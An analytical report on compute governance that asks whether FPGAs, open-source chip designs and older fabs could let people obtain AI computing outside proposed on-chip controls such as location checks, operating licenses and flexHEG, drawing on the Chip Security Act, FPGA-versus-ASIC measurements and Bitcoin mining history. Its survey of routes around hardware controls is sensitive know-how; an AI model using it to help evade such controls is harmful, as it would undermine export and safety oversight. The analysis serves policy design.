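# FPGAs, Open-Source Chip Designs and Older Fabs as Ways Around On-Chip Controls

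## What on-chip controls are and which chips they would miss

An on-chip control is hardware or firmware in a computer chip that reports, limits or licenses what the chip does. (Firmware is the low-level code that runs a device's parts.) Researchers and legislators have proposed such controls mainly for accelerators, the chips that train and run large AI models, because frontier developers need many of them and few companies can make them. A government might require a control so that it can trace smuggled chips, check that a developer is keeping to an agreement about AI training, or stop computing it has forbidden.

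A requirement for on-chip controls divides chips into governed chips, which carry the required control, and ungoverned chips, which don't. Ungoverned chips include those sold before the rule, those its definition leaves out, and those from makers beyond its reach. People could also create new ones by loading an openly published circuit design onto a reconfigurable chip or having the design manufactured in a plant with older equipment. How much that matters depends on how the controls work, who has to install them and which chips the law names.

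### How the controls work

The simplest on-chip control is a location check, which doesn't affect the chip's work. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signature, and the server verifies the signature and times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Slow network links make the chip seem farther away than it is, but they can't make it seem nearer. The key must not leave the chip, because the check locates whatever device holds the key.

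An operating license goes further, because the chip runs only while it holds a valid permit. In *Part II* of a three-part study for ARIA, a British government research agency, Petrie and Aarne (2025) sketch a version for existing accelerators. The manufacturer or a regulator would periodically issue authorizations, and modified firmware would let the chip keep operating only if it had received one. Two protections common in current devices stop the owner from swapping the firmware for a version without the check. With Secure Boot, a device runs only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. With rollback protection, it also rejects firmware whose version number is lower than one held in secure memory. The regulator could attach conditions to renewal, such as requiring that auditors first receive evidence of how the owner used the chip. Petrie and Aarne concede that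 Secure Boot does not fully withstand physical attacks.

Their main proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which adds to the accelerator a guarantee processor that checks its work against a set of rules and a secure enclosure that protects the hardware against tampering. In the most robust design, the guarantee processor has direct access to the data moving in and out of the accelerator, perhaps by replacing the network interface that links the accelerator to its neighbors, so nobody has to rely on the accelerator to report its own activity correctly. One worked example counts all the arithmetic in a training run spread over many accelerators, so that a developer could prove it had stayed under an agreed limit without showing anyone the model.

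To verify past conduct, the enclosure only needs to show traces of tampering. If a developer is making a commitment about the future, the enclosure must permanently disable the accelerator when someone breaks in. Otherwise, the owner could remove the guarantee processor and keep using the accelerator. The parties can change the rules later only if stakeholders they named in advance approve. The design is open source so that rival states can check it for backdoors.

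Petrie and Aarne wanted a system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. But they estimate that parts built into the accelerator itself would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, measured from when a manufacturer starts serious work to when the new chips displace the old ones in frontier development. Retrofitted parts would arrive sooner but would be easier to detach.

In all of these schemes, someone has to build the control into the chip or attach it afterwards. A license system cannot restrict a processor whose firmware doesn't check for a license. Aarne and Petrie (2025) accept this in *Part III* of the same study. They propose an international registry of fabs (chip-making plants), relevant chips and data centers, but still expect that malicious actors could get small amounts of unregistered computing power. They think this would probably not prevent governance of the most powerful models. That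 is plausible as long as the amounts stay small, but FPGAs and older fabs are two ways they might grow.

### The Chip Security Act

The U.S. bill closest to a mandate for on-chip controls is the Chip Security Act, H.R. 3447, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The committee's text would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced AI chips. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

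The phrase covers more than hardware. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) notes that on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers could all qualify. Commerce could therefore implement the act without requiring any on-chip control. The budget office estimates that the extra work would require ten employees and $12 million through 2031 at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that runs export controls.

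Critics have called the tracking mandates either infeasible or too weak. The Semiconductor Industry Association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that staff from Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker and a member of the association, told him privately that the company could do it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that the bill is too slow and too gentle. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, points out that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, and that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment.

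In June 2026, Huizenga (2026) offered an even softer version for the House's annual defense bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence or any physical change to hardware for location checks, and it does not apply to chips inside the United States. The legislation therefore covers location checks, but renewable operating licenses and flexHEG go well beyond it.

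The defense bill matters because Congress passes one every year. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that by July the Senate's version was set to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose consent the leaders needed, agreed on December 3 to attach all three. Congressional leaders had yet to release the final text, and the act was not law. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. Nvidia has meanwhile acted on its own, announcing on November 30 that firms outside the United States that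 rent out its chips must adopt tracking software that can support government audits, according to Faisal.

### From a text file to a working chip

The designer of a digital chip starts by describing the circuit in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which lists the chip's storage elements and the logic that moves data between them on each tick of the clock. The designer can write this code and test it in simulation alone on an ordinary computer, and anyone can copy, publish or download it like any other file. Synthesis software then translates the RTL into a network of simple logic elements, which can be turned into working hardware in two ways.

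One way is to use an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a finished chip with a large grid of configurable logic and wiring, along with some fixed circuits, called hard blocks, such as multipliers, memories or whole processors. Software places each piece of a design on the grid, chooses the connections and writes the result to a file called the bitstream. When the owner loads the bitstream, the FPGA behaves as the designed circuit until the owner loads another. A processor built from the configurable logic is called a soft core. Designers usually run the FPGA maker's software on their own machines. The maker sells the chip before anyone has chosen a design for it and normally has no occasion to see which designs are loaded onto it.

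The other way is to make a custom chip, or ASIC, whose circuits can't be changed after manufacture. The designer needs a process design kit (PDK), which contains the rules and component library for one manufacturing process. The foundry, a company that makes chips to other people's designs, supplies the kit. Software uses it to turn the design into a layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, commonly saved as a GDSII file. Sending the finished layout for manufacture is called tapeout. The foundry checks the layout against its rules, a mask maker puts the pattern of each layer onto plates called masks, and the fab uses the masks to build the layers on a silicon wafer over weeks or months. Another company often cuts the wafer, packages the chips and tests them. Customers with small designs can share one wafer and its costs on a shuttle, or multi-project wafer. The shuttle's organizer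 also handles their layouts.

Foundries name each generation of their technology, or process node, after a size in nanometers that no longer matches any one dimension on the chip. In this report, mature nodes are those at 28 nm and older. Their transistors are planar, meaning they lie flat in the silicon. At 16/14 nm and 7 nm, the leading foundries build transistors as upright fins instead, and American export law uses that difference.

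### Which chips a mandate would cover

A mandate needs a definition of the chips it covers, and the Chip Security Act borrows one. The original text, which the House Select Committee on China published, and Huizenga's later draft both point to Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips in the US export rules. The entry rests on a measure called total processing performance:

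TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which counts as two operations, hence the factor of 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip from 2020, peaks at 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992.

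A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's "applicable die area" in square millimeters, a die being the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The Bureau of Industry and Security set these thresholds in October 2023:

| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
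| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The density test catches small but efficient chips that a buyer could otherwise combine. Only dies with non-planar transistors count toward the applicable area, presumably to stop designers from lowering the density by adding cheap silicon made on older processes. A chip made entirely on a planar process has an applicable area of zero, so its density can't be calculated, and only the flat threshold of 4,800 clearly applies.

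It is hard to reach those thresholds with a chip made on a mature node. Google's first TPU, a 28 nm accelerator that the company began using in 2015, performs 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 736. The thresholds apply to each chip separately, so a building full of these accelerators would still fall outside the definition. Whether that would be a serious loophole depends on how many someone could make and power.

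Huizenga's draft narrows coverage further by excluding central processing units, network switch chips, and chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers. It also exempts pure foundries, which manufacture chips but do not design them. However, it covers "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" items, a phrase that Commerce could interpret broadly. FPGAs are hard to classify because the buyer decides what they compute, though the export rules do cover some of them. Under the draft, Commerce would also assess foreign chips every year. If enough of them came to market without security mechanisms, it could, under certain conditions, waive the American requirement entirely.

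### Routes, users and tasks

Someone who wants ungoverned computing without relying on old stock or exempt products has three routes, which differ in who else can see the design and what the user has to buy.

| Route | Others who handle the design | What the user buys |
|---|---|---|
| FPGA | Nobody, if the user runs the tools at home | Finished FPGAs |
| Small foundry order | Foundry, mask maker, packager, often a shuttle organizer | A share of a wafer, or a small run |
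| Own fab | Nobody outside | Manufacturing equipment, spare parts, materials |

The routes available depend on the user. An individual can buy an FPGA board and perhaps a place on a shuttle. A company can pay for engineers and a dedicated production run, but it has a name, a bank account and suppliers who might refuse it. A state can build or take over a fab and order its staff to keep quiet about it.

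"Useful computing" can also be judged by three tasks. The least demanding is ordinary private computing: writing documents, sending encrypted messages, keeping accounts. Current proposals would hardly affect it, since Huizenga's draft exempts central processing units, but a person who distrusts the direction of policy might want a machine whose every circuit can be inspected. Running an existing AI model requires more, because the user needs enough memory to hold the model and enough speed to get answers in reasonable time. One chip may be enough for a small model. Training a frontier model is far more demanding. It takes a large number of accelerators working together in a data center for weeks or months, and it is the task that flexHEG's designers most want to govern. A workaround that gives one person a trustworthy laptop might be no help to a state that wants to train such a model in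 secret.

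## How much performance an FPGA gives up against a custom chip

An FPGA needs more silicon and more power than a custom chip of the same generation, and it runs slower. The size of this penalty determines how much ungoverned computing someone could get from a given stock of FPGAs, and it varies greatly with the circuit. The penalty is large for plain logic but much smaller for work limited mainly by memory speed, such as generating text with a language model for a single user.

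### Lookup tables, routing and hard blocks

The basic element of an FPGA is the lookup table, a small memory that stores the output a logic circuit would give for every combination of inputs. A table with two inputs stores four bits. If those bits are 0, 0, 0 and 1, the table acts as an AND gate, because it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If they are 0, 1, 1 and 0, the same table outputs 1 only when its inputs differ. Commercial FPGAs use larger tables, often with six inputs and therefore 64 stored bits. Flip-flops next to the tables hold bits from one clock tick to the next.

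A useful circuit needs thousands of these tables connected in a particular pattern. Wires run between clusters of tables, with programmable switches wherever two wires might have to join. The bitstream supplies the stored bits that set the switches, as well as the bits in the tables.

Wiring takes up most of an FPGA. Kuon and Rose (2007), in *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, calculated that in one typical design the lookup table and flip-flop fill only 3.4% of the area of a cluster and its neighboring wires. Nearly all the rest makes the connections programmable. A custom chip needs about the same area for the logic and little of the remainder, so the FPGA should be at least 100 ÷ 3.4, or about 29, times as large. Programmability also makes the FPGA slower, because a signal passes through a series of switches where a custom chip would have a direct metal line. It increases power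 use too, because each change in a signal has to charge the extra wire and the transistors attached to it.

FPGA makers recover part of the loss with hard blocks. A multiplier built from lookup tables takes up many of them, whereas a hard multiplier needs programmable connections only around its edges. Hard memory blocks work the same way. The drawback is that the maker decides the number, size and location of the blocks. One of Kuon and Rose's test circuits grew when it used the hard multipliers, because it multiplied 5-bit numbers and the smallest multiplier on the chip was built for 9-bit ones.

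### Measurements from 2007 to 2018

Kuon and Rose implemented a varied set of RTL circuits twice each at 90 nm, once on Altera's Stratix II FPGA and once as a layout of standard cells, which are ready-made logic gates that software places and wires together. Some of the circuits came from a public repository and others from projects at the University of Toronto. They took the size, speed and power of the custom versions from the design tools rather than from manufactured chips.

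Circuits that used only lookup tables and flip-flops took, on average, 35 times as much area on the FPGA as on a custom chip, with a range from 17 to 54. Those that also used hard multipliers and memories averaged 18 times. These ratios count only the blocks each circuit used, while a buyer pays for the whole chip. But Kuon and Rose estimated that a design using every block on the chip could bring the ratio below five.

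The slowest path through a circuit, which sets the maximum clock speed, took 3.4 times as long on the fastest grade of the FPGA as on the custom chip, and 4.6 times as long on the slowest grade. Hard blocks barely reduced this delay, partly because signals had to travel to wherever Altera had put them. Dynamic power, which a chip spends on switching, was 14 times as high for plain logic when both versions ran at 33 MHz and so did the same work in the same time. Estimates of the power that leaks even when nothing switches ranged from 5.4 to 87 times as high, and Kuon and Rose drew no conclusion from them.

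The area and speed penalties multiply. To match a custom chip's throughput, an FPGA that runs 3.4 times slower needs 3.4 copies of a circuit that is already 35 times as large. That comes to 119 times the silicon, or more if the work doesn't divide perfectly among the copies.

*Quantifying the Gap Between FPGA and Custom CMOS to Aid Microarchitectural Design* (Wong, Betz and Rose, 2014) found a much larger speed penalty when comparing whole processors at 65 nm. The study used two OpenSPARC cores, whose RTL is public, and two Intel processors, the Atom and the larger Nehalem. The FPGA versions took 17 to 27 times the area of the custom chips and had 18 to 26 times the delay. The delay figures exclude the Nehalem core, which needed about three times the capacity of the largest FPGA of its generation. An earlier team had spread it over five FPGAs, and the links between them slowed it so much,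 to 520 kHz, that Wong and colleagues left it out.

The two delay figures differ mainly because they compare FPGAs with different kinds of custom chip. Kuon and Rose used chips built from standard cells. Commercial processors like Intel's are closer to full custom design, in which engineers size and arrange individual transistors, and research cited by Wong and colleagues found such circuits 3 to 8 times faster than standard-cell ones. Since standard-cell chips are 3.0 to 3.5 times faster than FPGAs, full custom circuits would be about 9 to 28 times faster than FPGAs, a range that includes the measured 18 to 26. A small team that sends an open design to a foundry would almost certainly use standard cells, so 3.0 to 3.5 times is the better estimate of its speed gain over an FPGA.

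The penalty also depends heavily on what a circuit is made of. Wong and colleagues found that memories, adders and multipliers needed 2 to 7 times as much area on an FPGA as on a custom chip, because the FPGA has dedicated hardware for them. Multiplexers, which select one signal out of several, needed more than 100 times as much. A design written for a custom chip may therefore run poorly on an FPGA until someone reworks it.

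An FPGA's newer manufacturing process can offset some of its area disadvantage. Wong and colleagues adjust for process node by assuming that each new node halves a circuit's area. On that assumption, a 17- to 27-fold area gap means that a processor on a leading-edge FPGA would be about as dense as a custom one made four to five nodes earlier. This comparison is rough because new nodes have not always halved the area, but it suggests why custom chips from older fabs could compete with new FPGAs.

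Neural networks consist mostly of multiplications, additions and memory accesses, so they should do relatively well on an FPGA. Boutros, Yazdanshenas and Betz (2018), in *You Cannot Improve What You Do not Measure*, tested this with three hardware designs for running image-recognition networks, each in three variants. On average, the FPGA versions took 8.7 times the area of the custom ones. They were 2.8 to 6.3 times slower when memory supplied data as fast as the circuits could use it. With a single bank of ordinary memory supplying 17 gigabytes per second, they were about 2 times slower on average, because the custom versions also spent much of their time waiting for data.

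Those results probably understate how much performance the FPGA gives up. The FPGA was a 20 nm part, while the custom versions used an older 28 nm process. Boutros and colleagues estimated the FPGA's area by shrinking a 65 nm figure to 28 nm under ideal scaling, an assumption they call optimistic. They also carried the FPGA designs over to custom silicon unchanged, although a team starting from scratch could fit in many more multipliers. Google's first TPU, a 28 nm accelerator, has almost 17 times as many multiply-accumulate units as the FPGA in Microsoft's Catapult data-center system and runs at 3.5 times the clock speed. If every unit completes one operation per clock cycle, the TPU's peak rate is about 60 times as high.

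All of these measurements describe chips that are now several generations old. *LUT-LLM* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer comparison, but with a GPU, the type of processor that does most AI work, rather than a custom chip containing the same circuit. It lists peak rates for AMD's V80 FPGA and Nvidia's A100 GPU, both made at 7 nm. The V80 reaches 25 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the A100 reaches 624 trillion, about 25 times as many. For 16-bit floating-point numbers, a common format in training, the rates are 5.3 trillion and 312 trillion, a ratio of about 59. The V80 figures assume the 250 MHz clock that the paper's design achieved, so a faster design would narrow the gap somewhat.

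### Why generating text for one user needs little arithmetic

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model itself is mostly a long list of numbers called weights. In a standard model, the chip has to fetch essentially every weight from memory to produce a token, multiply each one by a single value and add up the results. It then fetches them all again for the next token, which it cannot begin until it knows the previous one. As Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, explain, the chip uses each weight only once per fetch, so its arithmetic units sit idle while data arrives. Memory bandwidth therefore caps the speed:

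maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

A model with 8 billion weights stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each takes up 4 gigabytes, which the chip must read for every token. AMD's U280 and U55C boards pair a 16 nm FPGA with high-bandwidth memory that delivers 460 gigabytes per second, which caps them at 460 ÷ 4 = 115 tokens per second. That rate requires relatively little arithmetic. Each token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 16 billion operations in total, so 115 tokens per second require less than 2 trillion operations per second.

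With the same model, memory bandwidth limits the V80 to about 205 tokens per second (at 819 gigabytes per second) and the A100 to 500 (at 2,000 gigabytes per second). The A100's limit is only 2.4 times higher, although it does arithmetic 25 to 59 times faster. Bitcoin mining hardly uses memory, so bandwidth doesn't narrow the gap between FPGAs and custom chips there.

The cap falls as a conversation gets longer, because for each new token the chip must also read the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results from the preceding text. Patel and Singh calculate that for Meta's Llama 3 8B model, this cache is 0.54 gigabytes after about 4,000 tokens and 17.2 gigabytes after 128,000. The smaller cache would reduce the cap in the example from 115 to about 101 tokens per second. The larger one would reduce it to about 22, but it would not fit in the U55C's 16 gigabytes of memory.

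### Recent FPGA designs against GPUs

Whether an FPGA beats a GPU at this task depends on how many bytes each one reads and how close each comes to its cap. The FPGA won narrowly in results reported by He and colleagues. *FlexLLM* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger win for the FPGA, while *Cruella* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the GPU clearly faster. All three FPGA designs generate text for one user at a time (a batch size of one).

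| Source | FPGA board | Model | GPU baseline | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | U280, 16 nm | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | A100, 16-bit weights | FPGA 1.64 times as fast at generation |
| He and colleagues | V80, 7 nm | Qwen 3, 1.7 billion | A100, 16-bit weights | FPGA 1.46 times as fast overall |
| He and colleagues | V80, 7 nm | Qwen 3, 1.7 billion | A100, 8-bit weights | FPGA 1.21 times as fast overall |
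| He and colleagues | V80, 7 nm | Qwen 3, 1.7 billion | A100, 4-bit weights | FPGA 1.10 times as fast at generation |
| Yang and colleagues | U55C, 16 nm | Six models, 1 to 20 billion | A40, 8 nm, same weights as the FPGA | GPU 2.7 times as fast on average, 4.2 times with long contexts |

The FPGA win that Zhang and colleagues report is less impressive than it looks, because their FPGA used 4-bit weights while the GPU used 16-bit ones. The A100 has about four times the U280's bandwidth, but it also had to read about four times as many bytes, so bandwidth capped both chips at nearly the same speed. When Zhang and colleagues gave the A100 4-bit weights as well, only the V80 beat it on speed, and only when the model wrote long answers. They projected the V80's results from the U280 instead of measuring them on the board. Compression also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts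 text, from 8.94 to 12.68.

He et al. made a fairer comparison, with both chips at 7 nm and a 4-bit baseline for the GPU. Their design avoids most multiplication. It groups numbers in pairs and replaces each pair with the nearest of a small set of representative pairs, 64 for the incoming data and 16 for each group of weights. Only 64 × 16 = 1,024 combinations are then possible for a group, so the designers can calculate the results in advance and the FPGA can look them up. This suits the V80, which has 2.5 times the on-chip memory of the A100. But preparing the model takes about 10 hours of A100 time, so the method still depends on brief access to a GPU.

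The advantage may not hold for larger models. GPUs use their bandwidth poorly when a model is very small, and He and colleagues estimate that with a 32-billion-weight model their FPGA would run at 0.8 times the speed of the A100 with 4-bit weights. They also acknowledge that a well-tuned A100 was 2 to 6.37 times as fast as earlier FPGA designs. Both papers have commercial ties to AMD, which makes all three boards in the table. The company employs two of Zhang's coauthors, and Jason Cong, a senior author of both papers, has a financial interest in it.

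Yang and colleagues provide the fairest comparison, since their FPGA and GPU read the same compressed weights. Their version of Llama 3.1 8B keeps some layers at 16 bits, so the board reads 6.73 gigabytes per token. Its memory can supply 460 gigabytes per second, which caps the speed at 68 tokens per second. The board reached 36.8, or about 27 milliseconds per token. Reading the weights took about 19 of those milliseconds, because the FPGA's slow 185 MHz clock limited it to drawing 380 gigabytes per second. Most of the remaining time went on work that reads no weights, such as choosing the next token. More multipliers would not have helped, since the design uses only about a quarter of those on the chip and the memory could not feed any more.

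With short contexts, the A40 used on average 1.75 times as much energy per token as the FPGA, but at 16,000 tokens it used only 1.18 times as much. Yang and colleagues also list two earlier FPGA designs that generated about 53 and 55 tokens per second on boards with the same memory bandwidth of 460 gigabytes per second, running models of similar size with fewer bytes per token.

These speeds are good enough for someone who wants to run an existing model privately, since even 37 tokens per second is several times faster than most people read. The evidence shows that a single FPGA board can run a model of 8 billion weights at a useful speed, but it does not support a general claim that FPGAs beat GPUs at this task.

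### Large batches and training

The FPGA performs close to the GPU only while memory speed limits both. A company that serves many users at once can fetch each weight once and apply it to every user's next token. Each added user means more arithmetic per fetch, until the chip's arithmetic rate becomes the limit, and the FPGA reaches that limit with far fewer users than the GPU does.

The following ceilings are for a model with 8 billion weights, stored and processed at 8 bits, and use the bandwidths and peak rates that He and colleagues list. They leave out each user's key-value cache, which would lower all of them.

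| Users served at once | V80, total tokens per second | A100, total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 250 |
| 16 | 1,560 | 4,000 |
| 256 | 1,560 | 39,000 |

The V80 reaches the limit of its arithmetic capacity at about 15 simultaneous users, and adding more doesn't increase its total throughput. The A100's throughput keeps rising until it serves more than 150 users, when it is 25 times as fast as the V80. Yang and colleagues say their design would hit the same limit as the V80 because they gave it only enough arithmetic capacity for one user.

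Reading a long prompt has a similar effect even with one user, because all of the prompt's tokens are available at the start and the chip can process many of them for each weight it fetches. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the A100 had a clear advantage when the prompt was long and the answer short.

The FPGA is at an even greater disadvantage in training. Training processes large batches of text, so arithmetic is again the limit. It also usually needs 16-bit or more precise numbers, and the A100's peak speed at 16 bits is 59 times the V80's. Patel and Singh estimate that training Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. At their peak 16-bit rates, 1,000 A100s could do that much arithmetic in 27 days, while 1,000 V80s would need more than four years. Matching one A100 would take 59 V80s with a combined peak power of about 11 kilowatts, against 0.3 kilowatts for the GPU. Neither chip would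 reach its peak in practice, and the FPGA owner would also have to connect far more boards. Frontier models need much more computing than Llama 3 8B, so FPGAs are a poor way to train them in secret.

### Fixed silicon inside FPGAs

The parts that make modern FPGAs competitive are often ones the owner can't change. Kuon and Rose describe hard multipliers and memories as fundamentally similar to custom circuits. The same is true of the complete processors that many FPGAs now contain, and of the "AI engines" in some AMD devices, which are arrays of small fixed processors for neural-network arithmetic.

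A manufacturer could build on-chip controls, such as an operating license, into these components much as it could into a GPU. An owner who wanted to avoid those controls could build everything from lookup tables instead, but would then incur more of the penalty that Kuon and Rose measured. Many of these chips also have a fixed controller for high-bandwidth memory, which would be harder to do without because the FPGA's speed at generating text depends on that memory.

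## What Bitcoin mining shows about moving from FPGAs to custom chips

Someone who needs more computing than FPGAs can supply may decide to order custom chips. Bitcoin miners did this in 2012 and 2013, without an established chip company behind them. *Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon* (Taylor, 2013) describes how early users of the currency organized and paid for the work themselves, and considers how people in other fields could do the same. Their success suggests that strangers with modest funds can get custom chips made, but their chip was unusually easy to build.

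### The hashing task

Bitcoin's users keep a shared record of payments, and miners compete to add the next block to it. A miner takes the block's header, inserts a trial number (the nonce) and applies the SHA-256 function twice. SHA-256 turns its input into a 256-bit number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. If the result is below a target, the miner wins newly issued bitcoins. If not, the miner tries another nonce. Each SHA-256 calculation takes 64 rounds of additions, bit rotations and simple logic on 32-bit numbers. The attempts don't depend on each other, so twice as many circuits can make twice as many attempts in the same time.

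The network adjusts the target every 2,016 blocks to keep the average time per block near ten minutes. A miner's income therefore depends on its share of all the hashing and falls whenever other miners buy better hardware.

### From bought processors to custom chips

Miners used three kinds of off-the-shelf processor before they had custom chips. The hash rates below come from Taylor (2017), *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware*. The energy per hash is power divided by hash rate, except for the CPU, where it is a general estimate for CPUs from *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining* (2013).

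| Type and first use in mining | Example | Hashes per second | Joules per billion hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, January 2009 | Intel Core i7-990X | 33 million | about 4,000 |
| GPU, September 2010 | AMD Radeon HD 7970, 28 nm | 675 million | about 300 |
| FPGA, June 2011 | Board with four Xilinx Spartan-6 chips, 45 nm | 860 million | 45 |
| Custom chip, January 2013 | ASICMiner Block Erupter, 130 nm | 330 million | 7.6 |
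| 16 nm custom chip, mid-2015 | Bitmain Antminer S9, 189 chips | 13.5 trillion | 0.098 |

Bitcoin miners relied on FPGAs only briefly. FPGAs used much less energy than GPUs but cost more for the same hash rate, so a buyer needed a year or two of energy savings to recover the extra cost. Custom chips arrived before many buyers could do so.

The first custom mining chips were loosely based on the FPGA miners they replaced. A typical FPGA miner had separate hardware for every round of the hash, arranged as a pipeline that finished one attempt per clock cycle. ASICMiner's chip also finished one attempt per cycle, but it ran at about 330 MHz against the FPGA's 216 MHz and used a sixth of the energy per hash, even though the FPGA was made on a process three nodes newer. *Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimates that moving a custom chip from 130 nm to 40 nm cuts the energy per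 operation nearly sixfold, so the energy gap would have been far wider if both chips had been made on the same node.

The difference in price was even larger. The cheapest FPGA miner that Taylor lists cost $599, or about $720 per billion hashes per second. The first machines from Avalon, which used 110 nm chips, cost about $20 for the same rate. These are selling prices, which depend on demand as well as production cost. Within two months of its first delivery, Avalon was charging about $5,500 for a machine that had first sold for $1,299.

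### The first mining-chip makers

Butterfly Labs, a Kansas company that already sold FPGA miners, began taking orders for custom-chip machines in June 2012. It took in more than $250,000 on the first day, toward masks that cost about $500,000 for GlobalFoundries' 65 nm process. The blogger mrb wrote in *Company Announces 65nm Chip for Mining Bitcoins, Funded with Venture Capital* that it also had unnamed venture investors. Butterfly Labs used the newest process of the three early makers but had the most trouble. Its chip used four to eight times as much power as expected, so the company had to redesign every machine. *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing* (Xie, Davidson and colleagues, 2018) reports that customers waited until almost November 2013 for the last of the backlog.

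ASICMiner's three Chinese founders started in July 2012, partly to stop Butterfly Labs from becoming the only supplier. They explained their plan on internet forums and answered hundreds of questions about the chip and whether they could be trusted. In August, after finishing a first layout, they sold shares worth about $160,000 on GLBSE, an online exchange that priced shares in bitcoins. The exchange's owner later closed it amid rumors of an investigation by US securities regulators, according to the P2P Foundation, but the project survived. ASICMiner sent its 130 nm design for manufacture soon after September 22, showed a packaged chip on December 28 and had machines running by February 14, 2013, about seven months after the project began.

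Avalon sold 300 machines in advance for $1,299 each, which brought in nearly $400,000. One of its founders had earned the community's trust by designing a popular FPGA mining board. TSMC, the largest foundry, made the chip at 110 nm, and the first customer received a machine on January 30, 2013. It earned about 15 bitcoins on its first day. At that rate, it would have made back its advance price of 108 bitcoins in about a week.

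Orders this small were possible because older processes were cheap. In *ASIC Development Costs are Lower Than You Think*, mrb (2013) estimated from the companies' own statements that a first batch, including design, masks and packaging, cost about $150,000 at 130 nm, $200,000 to $300,000 at 110 nm and $500,000 at 65 nm. A commenter with experience of chip projects replied that he had never seen a team finish even the design for less than $500,000. mrb agreed that most chips are far more complex and that nobody in the United States or Europe could match the lowest figure. Khazraee and colleagues, who assume San Diego salaries and include the engineering for a complete server, estimate $790,000 for a 130 nm mining chip.

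Some newcomers reached foundries through intermediaries. Bitcoin Wiki's *List of Bitcoin mining ASICs* lists two facilitators for the chipmaker BitFury: IMEC, a research institute, and Europractice, a service that gives universities and small companies access to foundries. CoinTerra (2013) announced its 28 nm chip jointly with a design company, Open-Silicon. Taylor mentions delays at Butterfly Labs' foundry but no refusals. However, mining chips broke no rule that foundries had to enforce, so their history is weak evidence of what foundries would do if the law required them to screen designs.

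### Leading nodes and fewer makers

Once custom chips had displaced GPUs and FPGAs, their makers competed with each other. Taylor counts more than 37 custom-chip efforts by 2017. One of the best early designs was BitFury's 55 nm chip. According to Zeptobars' *Bitfury* (2013), its designer had worked on a few FPGA projects but had never made a custom chip. He skipped the usual trial on a shuttle and paid for a full set of masks, and the chip worked the first time. It used 0.8 joules per billion hashes, while 28 nm chips from HashFast and CoinTerra used 1.1 or more.

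Clever design could not keep a chipmaker ahead for long. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) calculated in *The Accelerator Wall* that hashing speed per square millimeter of custom silicon rose 510-fold between the first 130 nm chips and those at 16 nm. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, and design improvements for only about 1.7. Moving from FPGAs to custom chips had brought a large one-time gain, after which miners depended on foundries for nearly all further progress.

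They also had to move quickly. At the average rate of increase in mining difficulty, a machine earned 57% of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months, so a late delivery could ruin the buyer. Makers responded by running their newest chips in their own data centers. ASICMiner had begun this way, and in 2013 it controlled about 9% of the network's hashing while selling hardware to its competitors, according to CoinDesk's *ASIC bitcoin miner arms race*. HashFast and CoinTerra went out of business. By 2017 Taylor could name only two main contenders, Bitmain and BitFury, both with 16 nm chips. Mining chips had reached 7 nm by May 2020, according to *A Generalised Logical Layered Architecture for Blockchain Technology* (2021).

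Unlike miners, people who want ungoverned computing for their own use could choose a node by cost, because their work doesn't lose value when someone else buys a faster chip. For Bitcoin, Khazraee and colleagues found that a 250 nm chip became the cheapest once the equivalent GPUs would cost $610,000 to buy and run. A 16 nm chip became the cheapest only at $5.6 billion.

### Why AI is harder to put on a custom chip

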